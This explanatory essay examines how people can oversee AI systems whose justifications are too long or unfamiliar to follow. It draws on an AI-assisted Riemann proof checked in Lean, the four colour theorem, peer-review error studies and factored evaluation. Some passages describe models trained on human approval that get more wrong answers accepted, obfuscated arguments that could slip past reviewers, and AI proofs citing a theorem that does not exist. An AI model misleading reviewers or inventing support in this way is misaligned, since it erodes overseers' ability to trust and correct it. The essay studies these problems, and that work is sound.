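# When justifications from AI systems exceed what a human reviewer can follow

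## What does it mean that a justification is too long for a person to follow?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person decides whether to accept what the system concludes or proposes. Mostly, the person reads the system's reasons for recommending a treatment, rewriting a program or stating a theorem, and judges whether they are good enough. This works as long as the person can read and understand the reasons. But an AI system may give correct reasons that are too long for anyone to read in a career, or that depend on ideas the reader has never encountered.

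The clearest cases come from mathematics, because a correct mathematical argument settles a question for good. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written as computer code, which no person has read all the way through.

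A justification is the set of reasons someone gives for a conclusion or action, laid out so that others could in principle examine them. The prover is the party that supplies it, here usually an AI system. The reviewer is the person who must decide whether to accept the result.

### Following and checking

A person follows an argument when they understand it well enough to explain why its steps lead to its conclusion, and checks it when they establish that the steps are valid. People usually do both together, and everyday speech barely distinguishes them, but a person can do either without the other.

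Adding up the odd numbers from 1 always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This can be proved with algebra. The first odd number is 1, which is 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². So the pattern always holds. Anyone who knows the rules of algebra can check each line, and so confirm the theorem, and still have no idea what odd numbers have to do with squares.

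The student checked the argument without following it, and his sister does the reverse. She gets a picture of a square of dots, with a border of dots along two sides that turns it into the next larger square. She sees at once why the theorem works, but she hasn't counted the dots in the border. If the border needed 2n + 2 dots, the picture would feel just as convincing, but the theorem would be false.

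A machine can do the checking. Lean is a proof assistant, software that tests each step of a proof that an author has written out formally. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof as correct a day after its release and looked forward to the work of explaining the ideas in it. The number theorist behind Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) remarks that in "olden times" a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that proof and understanding are now "two quite different things".

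People can also follow a justification to different degrees. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao listed three AI-assisted results in order of how "digested" they were (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). By his account, a result on the Euler equations of fluid flow had a human-readable paper. A result on the related Navier–Stokes equations had a paper whose strategy was broadly clear but which still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof had no paper. All three had a formal version in Lean, so the ranking measures only how far people had got in understanding them.

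### Length, expertise and concepts

The simplest way a justification can become too long for a reviewer to follow is by having too many steps, even if each one is easy. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the proof as Alpöge released it. Suppose a reviewer reads one line a second without pausing or rereading. She would need about 4,700 hours, or 590 eight-hour days, which is nearly two and a half years at 250 working days a year. That pace leaves no time to think about a line or connect it with one she read months earlier. If she gave each line a minute, she would need about 140 years. A team of 590 people could read the proof in a day at one line a second, but no member of the team would have followed the whole proof.

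A reviewer may also be unable to follow a short justification because she lacks the expertise. A hospital manager who must approve an AI system's change to a drug protocol might read two pages of pharmacology in ten minutes and not understand them. Somebody else could, so she has to find that person and decide whether to believe him. In the Riemann case, even specialists have the same problem with much of the argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge himself admits that he has little mastery of some of it.

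The problem is worse when the argument uses concepts that no person yet has, because no human expert can explain them. Archimedes was as able as anyone alive in his time, but he could not have followed even a single page of quantum mechanics, and nobody around him could have helped. A reviewer in this position can learn the concepts only from the AI system that made the argument, whose claim is under review.

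Formal mathematics partly solves the problem of unfamiliar concepts. In a proof assistant, the author has to define every new concept from older ones, down to the axioms, so a machine can check a proof however strange its ideas are. A person who expands those definitions gets an argument in familiar terms, but it is far longer, which brings back the problem of length. Fields outside mathematics usually lack such a foundation. If an AI system recommends a policy based on a concept that nobody shares, there are no axioms from which to rebuild that concept.

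### Why reading does not tell good reasons from bad ones

All of this assumes that the reasons are correct, which a reviewer faced with 17 million lines cannot take for granted. She may have correct reasons that she cannot follow, or a wrong argument of the same length. The stated reasons may also have played no part in the result. For example, a lending system could list an applicant's income and debts when it actually based its decision on the applicant's address.

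Reasons composed after the fact do no harm for a theorem, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however it was found. They matter a good deal for an action, because the reviewer usually wants to know what the system is aiming at and what it will do next time, and such reasons can be true and relevant without showing either.

A reviewer cannot tell these cases apart by reading. A correct argument and a wrong one may differ in a single step, so a person who gets through only a small part of either will most likely see only good steps. A prover that writes fluently will do so whether its argument is right or wrong. Even a complete check of the argument would not reveal that the stated reasons were not the real ones, because the text alone does not show whether the system that wrote it relied on those reasons.

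Careful expert reading has the same weakness to a lesser degree. On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft of a rival proof of the hypothesis in its generalized form, written without AI. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former teacher, had looked closely at it for months, and Vakil said it was "so far looking good". Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found using AI models. Persiflage has low expectations of the draft but does not take the AI reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. Neither the months of expert reading nor the hours of AI-assisted reading settled whether the argument works.

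A reader can even follow one argument while a machine verifies a different one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI had announced with both a written proof and a Lean proof. The paper shows that the two proofs do not correspond. Someone who worked through the written proof would not have been studying the argument that Lean accepted, and Lean's acceptance was no evidence for the written proof.

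### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians ran into a justification of this kind fifty years before the Riemann proof. In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England when he noticed that he needed only four colours to make neighbouring counties different. The question of whether four colours are always enough reached the London professor Augustus De Morgan that year. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) recounts that an answer took more than a century. Alfred Kempe published a widely acclaimed proof in 1879, but eleven years later Percy Heawood noticed that it failed in one case. Kempe's readers could have explained how the argument was meant to work, but none of them had properly checked that case.

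Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced their proof of the four colour theorem in June 1976. Its plan is not hard to follow. If any map needs five colours, there must be a smallest such map. A patch of neighbouring countries is *reducible* if any map containing it can be shrunk so that a four-colouring of the smaller map can be carried back to the original. The smallest five-colour map cannot contain a reducible patch, because every smaller map needs at most four colours. A list of patches is *unavoidable* if every candidate for the smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list of reducible patches therefore proves the theorem, because the smallest five-colour map would have to contain one of those patches but cannot contain any of them.

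Appel and Haken's list had 1,834 patches, later cut to 1,482, and it took over a thousand hours of computer time to show that each was reducible. They argued by hand that the list was unavoidable. They gave each country a charge of six minus the number of its neighbours. In maps of the relevant kind, these charges always add up to 12. They then used 487 rules to move charge between countries without changing the total. Because the total is positive, some positive charge must remain somewhere, and the laborious part was showing that a patch from the list is always close by. The details filled more than 400 pages of microfiche.

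The part of the proof done by hand has a worse record than the part done by computer, though much of the unease at the time was about the computer. Others repeated the reducibility computation with different programs on different machines. Ulrich Schmidt checked about 40 percent of the unavoidability argument for a 1981 master's thesis and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected it, along with several others, in a 1989 book. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) still called verifying the 487 rules an immense task and noted that apparently nobody had ever made a full independent check.

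Nobody now seriously doubts the four-color theorem. Four mathematicians cut the list of patches to 633 in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner checked a proof with the proof assistant Coq. But two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas, one of the four, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Mathematicians were still working on it in 2026, when Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* described how a proof can leave people dissatisfied if the argument is too convoluted or gives no insight into why the result is true.

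The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko named the difficulty in 1979. He held that a proof must be convincing, formalizable (resting on logical relations alone), and *surveyable*, meaning that human mathematicians can go through it and verify it. In his view, Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable because it used a computer to fill a gap that no person could fill. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and varies with the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students find it too hard, so he found it odd to reject one because professors do. Teller seems right that surveyability depends on the reader, so calling a proof unsurveyable is most useful when we also say who would be checking it and how much time they would have.

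Long justifications are older than computers. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page, nearly successful proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Mathematicians mostly ignored him, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages. The 1963 proof of Feit and Thompson's odd order theorem took 255 pages, over ten times the length of what group theorists then considered a long paper. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills hundreds of journal articles and probably 10,000 to 20,000 pages. In 2016 a computer search settled a question about Pythagorean triples with a 200-terabyte proof.

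People using AI can produce justifications this long faster and on a wider range of subjects. The classification of finite simple groups occupied a community of mathematicians for decades. Alpöge and a model worked for some months on a written version of his proof, and their attempts passed 250,000 pages. Unlike the 200-terabyte proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, those pages did not repeat one routine calculation over a vast number of cases.

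### Two ways for a review to fail

A reviewer who cannot rely on reading needs some other procedure, and a procedure can go wrong in two directions. It is *sound* if it rarely or never accepts a false claim. It is *complete* if it usually or always accepts a true claim that the prover defends honestly. (The condition about honest defence is there because a true claim with a bad argument behind it has not earned acceptance.)

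Either property is trivial to get alone, since a reviewer can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. A reviewer who rejects every argument they cannot follow keeps out long wrong arguments, but would also have rejected the Riemann proof.

The soundness of a proof checker can itself be proved. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as the Lean and Mathlib communities point out. That guarantee is relative to set theory, so it holds if the usual foundations of mathematics do. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for checking a medical recommendation or a change to a power grid. In those cases, someone has to estimate how often the check would accept a false claim, allowing for a prover that is trying to get one through.

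Researchers have four main methods for reviewing justifications they cannot follow. Decomposition splits the argument into small claims that different reviewers can judge separately. In debate, a second AI system attacks the argument, and a judge weaker than either system decides which is right. Spot checks examine only a few steps, usually chosen at random. Trusting a verified process means accepting a conclusion because it has passed through a procedure, such as a proof assistant, whose reliability people have established separately.

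## How well do people check long arguments?

How much anyone needs these four methods depends on how well people can check an argument just by reading it. Researchers have mostly measured this on short material: a proof of a few lines, a journal article, a spreadsheet. Some show several experts the same argument and see whether they agree. Others plant errors in a text and count how many the readers report, which is the better test, because experts can all agree and all be wrong. (Experiments in which people see only a fragment of an argument, like those of the research organisation Ought, or listen to two AI systems debating it, test a different kind of review.)

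### Mathematicians judging short proofs

In 2012 Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of research mathematicians and undergraduates who were deciding whether short arguments were valid proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features of the text. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out the unstated reason one line follows from another. They still sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

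In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 research-active mathematicians a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When the researchers gave those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it, most still accepted it.

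The people who accepted the proof heard the objection and thought it didn't matter, which suggests that the disagreement was over how much a proof may leave out. Two careful readers can check every line of the same argument and still disagree about whether to accept it.

The calculus argument may have been a borderline case. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might see them differently. They agreed strongly about typical proofs that used standard methods of inference. The disputed arguments were short enough to read in one sitting, so the disagreement had little to do with length.

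Outside the laboratory, mathematicians often don't read proofs line by line. In a 2011 study, Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos found that mathematicians use three strategies with their colleagues' proofs: reading line by line, reading in larger blocks, and relying on the authority of other mathematicians who have read the proof. Relying on authority is reasonable as long as somebody has read the proof, but there may be no such person when the proof is new and comes from an AI system.

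Expertise also helps people judge ordinary prose arguments, though less than one might hope. Jarrett (2016), in *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, describes an experiment in which Sarah von der Mühlen and colleagues asked 20 psychologists (advanced doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers) and 20 first-year psychology students to judge the arguments in two texts of about 400 words each. The psychologists were right about 80 percent of the time and the students about 70 percent. The gap was wider on weak arguments, of which the psychologists spotted nearly 80 percent and the students 60 percent.

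The researchers told both the psychologists and the students to judge the arguments by their internal consistency and quality, and to set aside what they already believed. The psychologists did this a little over 40 percent of the time and the students about 12 percent. The psychologists also took longer, so patience may explain some of their advantage. But even the psychologists, who were trained readers with a page of text and explicit instructions, accepted about one weak argument in five.

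### Errors planted in journal articles

Peer review is a more realistic test, and reviewers do worse at it. In a study published in 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it out for review. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found, but reviewers who knew who the authors were recommended rejection more often.

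Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2008, described in *Keep calm and carry on*. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and approached more than 600 BMJ reviewers, of whom between 418 and 522 reviewed each paper. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, or about 30 percent. They had enough guidance on what to look for, because the papers reported randomised trials, which have to meet special requirements that a reviewer can check one by one, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

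People can miss errors in an argument's main inference as well as in its details. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68 percent of the reviewers of a made-up manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

Limited time may be one reason reviewers miss errors. The systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* includes a BMJ trial in which reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, whether or not they had received training. Across four trials with 616 reviewers, training had no clear effect on the quality of the reports. However, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes reform of scientific publishing, trained reviewers in the BMJ trial found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, though this advantage had gone six months later.

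These counts probably understate what reviewers notice. A reviewer who has found two fatal faults may stop and recommend rejection, and one who sees a smaller fault may not mention it. But an editor learns only what the reviewer writes down, and many mistakes are still published. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 randomly chosen published papers on AI. It flagged 316 possible mistakes. The researchers examined each one by hand, confirmed 263 and judged 86 of those to be substantive. The checker found more than four confirmed mistakes per paper and probably missed others, since it caught only 60 percent of the errors that the researchers planted in a separate test.

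AI reviewers now do fairly well at finding planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. These results can't be compared directly with the BMJ reviewers' 30 percent, because the papers and errors were different, and Litvak did not test human reviewers or count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. These misses may be more relevant to human readers than the scores are, because a reader can notice missing information only by knowing what should be there.

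### Does length itself make checking worse?

The BMJ experiments show that people miss errors in articles of ordinary length, but not that they would miss fewer in shorter ones. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to plant the same kinds of error in texts of different lengths and give readers time in proportion to the length. Neither the proof studies nor the peer-review studies did this.

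The nearest measurements come from software. In 2006 Jason Cohen of the company Smart Bear analysed about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, which makes networking equipment. Reviewers reported fewer defects per line when they had more lines to review, and Cohen recommended reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. But nobody had planted the defects, so nobody knows how many there were to find. Large changes may contain more routine code with few defects in it, and we can't tell from Cohen's figures how much of the drop was due to this, to fatigue, to haste or to length itself.

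In an experiment published in 1999, Raymond Panko planted errors in a spreadsheet. Sixty students inspected it alone and then met in groups of three to inspect it again. Alone, they caught 63 percent of the errors and tended to overestimate how well they had done. The groups caught 83 percent. Everyone had the same spreadsheet, so the experiment can't measure the effect of length, but it is relevant to the obvious remedy of using more people to check long arguments.

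If each student had an independent 63 percent chance of catching each error, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.37³, or about 5 percent, and a group should have caught about 95 percent of the errors. The groups caught far fewer because some errors were hard for nearly everyone, so a third reader tended to miss what the first two had missed. In the group sessions, students found no new errors and only pooled the ones they had already found. Extra readers are still worth having, but each one adds less than they would if readers missed errors independently.

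### Wrong answers with good explanations

A convincing explanation can make a reader worse at spotting a wrong answer. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims, some with passages from a search engine and some with explanations by a language model. People who read the explanations worked faster and were about as accurate as those who read the search results. But when the explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it. Giving them explanations both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but they still did no better than with search. The explanations were short, so the workers relied on them too much because they trusted them, not because they couldn't follow them.

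Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that the usual way of training a model can make the problem worse. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train it to produce answers that get high ratings. Wen's team gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long passage, or its solutions to programming problems. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because raters in a hurry approve some wrong answers and the training makes similar answers more common.

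Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a larger share of their answers is correct, but readers still have to find the wrong ones, and they have lost one of the old cues. Terence Tao told Live Science (*Proof by intimidation*) that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal." In August 2026 he added in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) that when people write up a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show a reader where to slow down. In a polished AI proof, the routine and difficult steps may look equally easy. Tao is reporting his experience as a reader, and nobody seems to have tested this with planted errors, but it agrees with what expert referees found when they graded AI proofs in 2026.

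Using another model as the judge can introduce its own bias. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges of university-level proofs with more than 1,000 hours of human evaluation. Several judges inflated the average score, including Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.18 and Llama 4 Maverick by 0.36, in a test where people gave the best AI solver an average of 0.91. Those judges are now old, but researchers could discover the inflation only by having people mark the proofs too.

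### What expert referees made of AI proofs

The fullest record of people checking AI-written arguments comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round with formal grading. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions of up to twelve pages each, and thirty experts met at Harvard for two days in June to referee them. Two or three specialists in the relevant field reviewed each solution without being told which system had written it.

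The referees graded each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The editors suggested that referees call a revision minor if they would trust a competent mathematician in the field to fix the error without needing to check the correction. By the editors' final decisions, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, with five flawless and twelve needing minor revisions. The other 22 failed, so more than half were not usable proofs.

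Length rarely made a solution hard to check. Referees repeatedly found that the routine parts were worked out in careful detail, while the hardest step got only a sentence about "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. One solution to the fourth problem deduced the answer from a theorem, supposedly from the literature, that was essentially the statement to be proved. The theorem does not exist, and all three referees noticed.

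A solution to the fifth problem was more likely to mislead a reader. It had to show that a certain random process settles into at most one long-run pattern. At the key point it cited a known result as holding everywhere, when the result holds only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. All three referees rejected the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. A reader could have found every line plausible without looking up the cited theorem.

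One sentence can also take longer to check than the rest of a proof. A solution to the eighth problem presented a claim as a known result, but the claim is not in the literature. The solution cited two sources for it, one that covered only a special case and one that was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time considering how to prove it. They came up with some ideas, then debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution.

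Correct proofs could also be hard to follow, even for specialists reading twelve pages at most. All three referees accepted one system's solution to the sixth problem, but one found it "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because the technical arguments were tangled together and came with no motivation. Another correct solution, to the first problem, was sometimes so pedantic that the referees lost the train of thought.

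*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI checkers against a set of undisputed referee verdicts. To build the set, the researchers dropped one error-ridden system and kept only the solutions on which referees agreed, which left 16 out of about 30. Some of the disagreement was over grades. For example, one referee wanted minor revisions to a solution because of its wording, while another called the same solution essentially flawless. Abouzaid and colleagues describe disputes only about how bad a flawed proof was or how polished a correct one was, and mention no case where one referee would have passed a proof that another rejected.

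This is the most encouraging result for human checking so far. Experts with enough time do catch fluent but wrong arguments that are a few pages long, whereas Wen's subjects, who had ten minutes, often did not. However, nobody planted errors in the AI solutions, so there is no way to tell how many the referees missed. The problems also already had human proofs, and several reports compare an AI solution with the human one. Referees would have no human proof to compare against on an open problem.

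By the third batch, in October 2026, the systems were right more often. First Proof (2026) reports that the best of five systems, an academic one called ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. Thirty reviewers graded the solutions over two days, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). A third of ProofCouncil's responses still got a negative average score for exposition. The organisers also began to deduct points for wrong solutions, while a blank answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this makes the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation.

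That burden is easy to work out. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider an expert who receives many AI solutions, of which a share p are valid. Suppose an automatic filter throws out a share r of the invalid solutions, and by mistake a share f of the valid ones. For each valid solution that survives, the expert has to review this many in all:

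1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

If one solution in twenty is valid, an expert without a filter reads twenty to find one. On a set of research-level problems, Nie and colleagues' filter removed 58 percent of invalid solutions when allowed to lose at most 5 percent of valid ones. At those rates, the expert would read between nine and ten to find a valid one. The filter cuts the number of solutions to read by about half, but it doesn't make the remaining proofs easier to check.

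The filter has one AI component propose specific errors and another judge whether each is real and serious. In one test, the same model was much better at judging a named error than a whole solution. Its chance of correctly ranking a bad item against a good one rose from 68 percent to 90 percent. People might not show the same gap, though *To Err Is Human* evidently involved researchers going through 316 suggested mistakes and settling each one.

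### From twelve pages to thousands

The second batch gives a rough idea of how fast experts can referee unfamiliar proofs. Thirty people worked for two days, for a total of 60 working days. If all 39 solutions had run to the full twelve pages and had three referees each, that would be about 1,400 pages of reading, or 23 pages per person per day. The actual pace was slower because many solutions had only two referees. At 23 pages a day, one expert would need about 40 working days to read Masullo's 940-page draft, which is consistent with the months Conrad spent on it. The 250,000 pages that Alpöge and Claude produced while trying to write up the Riemann proof would take one expert more than 40 years.

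Readers' accuracy is harder to extrapolate than the time they take, because even a constant rate of missed errors has very different consequences at different lengths. Suppose a text has one serious error per 100 pages and its readers catch 90 percent of them. Both numbers are invented, and the catch rate is higher than any in the BMJ experiments. The chance that a serious error survives is about 1 percent in a twelve-page proof and about 60 percent in 940 pages. In 250,000 pages, the readers would miss about 250 serious errors.

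A theorem can be true even if its proof contains an error that reviewers missed. The error Schmidt found in the four colour proof was significant, but Appel and Haken repaired it. Competent authors can often repair a long argument because they understand why the result should hold and can find another way to prove it. Whether AI-written arguments can be repaired as often is an open question. The First Proof referees found some gaps that any specialist could fill, but also central claims that had no support.

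There are also reasons to think the catch rate would fall with length. A referee checking a twelve-page proof can remember a definition from page 2 when it comes up again on page 11. Over 800 pages, a term's meaning might change slightly, and two people who each read half would find nothing wrong in their half. The experiments can't show how often readers would miss that kind of error, because their texts were too short to contain one. Most of the planted errors also weren't placed where an author would put them to get past a reviewer. Schroter's team spread theirs through the papers to see what reviewers would find. A system trained on human approval, like the one Wen and colleagues studied, drifts towards errors that reviewers miss, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of its errors than of planted ones, even in arguments of the same length.

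## What is gained and lost by splitting an argument into small steps?

Nobody can referee a 250,000-page proof the way experts can referee a twelve-page one. One way around this is decomposition, in which each reviewer judges a short piece of the argument and someone combines the verdicts. Researchers call it *factored evaluation* when people use it to judge an argument someone else supplied.

Suppose an AI system recommends that a city close a bridge before winter. The recommendation is the root claim, and the system supports it with three subclaims: the main cables have lost 30 percent of their strength, cables that weak can't safely carry traffic and snow together, and nobody can repair them before the snow comes. Each subclaim has its evidence beneath it, such as an inspection report or a load calculation. If the evidence is long, the system splits it again. This produces a tree with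 the recommendation at the top and pieces at the bottom that a person can judge in a few minutes.

Some reviewers each see one subclaim with its evidence and decide whether the evidence supports it. Another sees the root claim and the three subclaims, without the evidence, and decides whether the bridge should close if all three are true. The city accepts the recommendation only if every reviewer is satisfied. A person has then judged every inference in the argument, though nobody has followed the whole of it. The city can handle a longer argument by hiring more reviewers, and the engineer who checks the load calculation doesn't need to know anything about repair contracts.

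### Iterated amplification

Training a model on human approval stops working when the questions are too hard for people to judge the answers. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei developed *iterated amplification* to address this problem in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model can answer harder subquestions, so the person can take on a harder question in the next round, and no one has to judge a hard answer as a whole.

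The method depends on a hypothesis, usually called factored cognition, that people can assemble hard judgments from small ones, each made by someone who sees only a little of the problem. Christiano and his co-authors didn't test it. Their tasks were algorithmic puzzles with a known way to split the problem, such as finding the shortest path through a network (a point's distance to the destination is one more than the smallest distance from any of its neighbours). A program did the splitting in place of a person. The model learned these tasks with only a modest slowdown compared with one trained on the correct answers. So the training can work when a good decomposition exists, but these experiments don't show whether one exists for a medical judgment or a policy.

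People working on a hard problem usually learn which question to ask next from the answer to the last one, and many of their early questions turn out to be useless. If finding the right questions is most of the work, dividing the answering among many people doesn't help much. Reviewers have an easier task than solvers because the prover has already solved the problem and can supply the tree of steps. But the prover then also decides how to split the argument, and could produce an obfuscated argument, which is a wrong argument split into steps that all look plausible.

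### Ought's film reviews

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes the most direct test of factored evaluation, which used arguments about film reviews. An expert read a randomly chosen review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations as evidence against each step.

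Each argument came in three versions. A depth-0 tree contained only the claim, a depth-1 tree added quotations from the review for and against it, and a depth-2 tree put subclaims between the claim and the quotations. In a depth-2 tree, one participant might see a single subclaim with its quotations, while another saw the root claim and judged how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. Participants judging a step did not see the full review, and Ought kept them from seeing the other steps as far as possible.

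Participants gave each step a probability, and at least four people judged every step that Ought analysed. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. To turn several probabilities into one verdict, Ought had to choose which judge counted (the median one, say, or the most sceptical) and how high that judge's probability had to be. For each depth, the researchers looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80 percent of the accepted claims true. The best rules gave these results:

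| Tree | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 26 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 24 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 24 of 25 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

The rule for bare claims caught all 26 false claims without evidence, by rejecting nearly everything, so catching 24 of 25 with evidence is less impressive than it sounds. When participants were asked simply to guess whether the bare claims were true, they were right on 20 of 51. The evidence made it possible to accept some true claims as well. Splitting the case into subclaims added hardly any further benefit, and Ought could not tell whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

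Even these figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rules after seeing the data. The best-performing rule for depth 2 passed a step only if even the most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23 percent chance of being true. Under a rule that looks just as reasonable, where a step passes if the judge a quarter of the way up from the most sceptical gives it more than a 50 percent chance, nine of the 25 false claims got through and twelve of the 24 true ones failed. The results depended this much on the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step. For most steps, the average judge also thought the claim more likely true than not, even when the expert had made it up to be false.

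Ought examined the nine false claims that passed under the second rule and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that the film was spreading. These seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and a quotation can't show that something is missing.

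Other steps looked sound only out of context. A claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotations calling them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults. This was clear from remarks scattered through the review, but a judge could see at most 200 characters on either side of a quotation, and no passage of that length made it clear.

True claims often failed because the evidence for them was spread out. In one review, a whole paragraph of description conveyed the critic's approval of a film, but no single sentence in it would convince anyone. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases and with the complicated steps that had confused judges. But these arguments had only about four steps and concerned page-long texts, and Ought's staff had picked claims to suit depth-2 trees. It isn't obvious that the same judges would do better with forty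 steps.

Later experiments handed much of the work to models. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise whole novels by summarising short passages, then repeatedly summarising the summaries. The people who trained it had to judge only one small summarising task at a time. Readers who knew the books gave 15 percent of the summaries at least five out of seven, and a few were about as good as human ones. But many read like lists of events, keeping much of what happened but losing what the book was about. In 2023, Charlie George and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought split model-written summaries into single claims and had a model check each one against the source. This detected invented content with 76 percent accuracy on a standard test, the best result at the time. Today's models would presumably do much better at both tasks,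 but a long argument needs so many judgments that some may still be wrong even if each one is more accurate.

### A thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which is right with probability 99.9 percent, and that errors in different steps are independent. The chance that every step is right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a prover makes one mistake per thousand steps on average, nearly two thirds of its thousand-step arguments will contain a mistake. For 99 percent of these arguments to be free of mistakes, each step would have to be right about 99.999 percent of the time.

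Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose that an argument is entirely sound and that reviewers wrongly reject 1 percent of sound steps. If one rejection sinks the argument, the chance that it passes is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. Such a review keeps out wrong arguments, but only because it keeps out practically everything. It is sound and nowhere near complete, like Ought's rule for bare claims.

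Assigning more reviewers to each step makes a sound argument less likely to be rejected by mistake. If three reviewers judge each step independently and the majority decides, they wrongly reject a sound step about 3 times in 10,000, and a sound argument of 1,000 steps passes 74 percent of the time. With five reviewers per step, it passes 99 percent of the time. This takes 5,000 judgments instead of 1,000, but the improvement is well worth the extra work.

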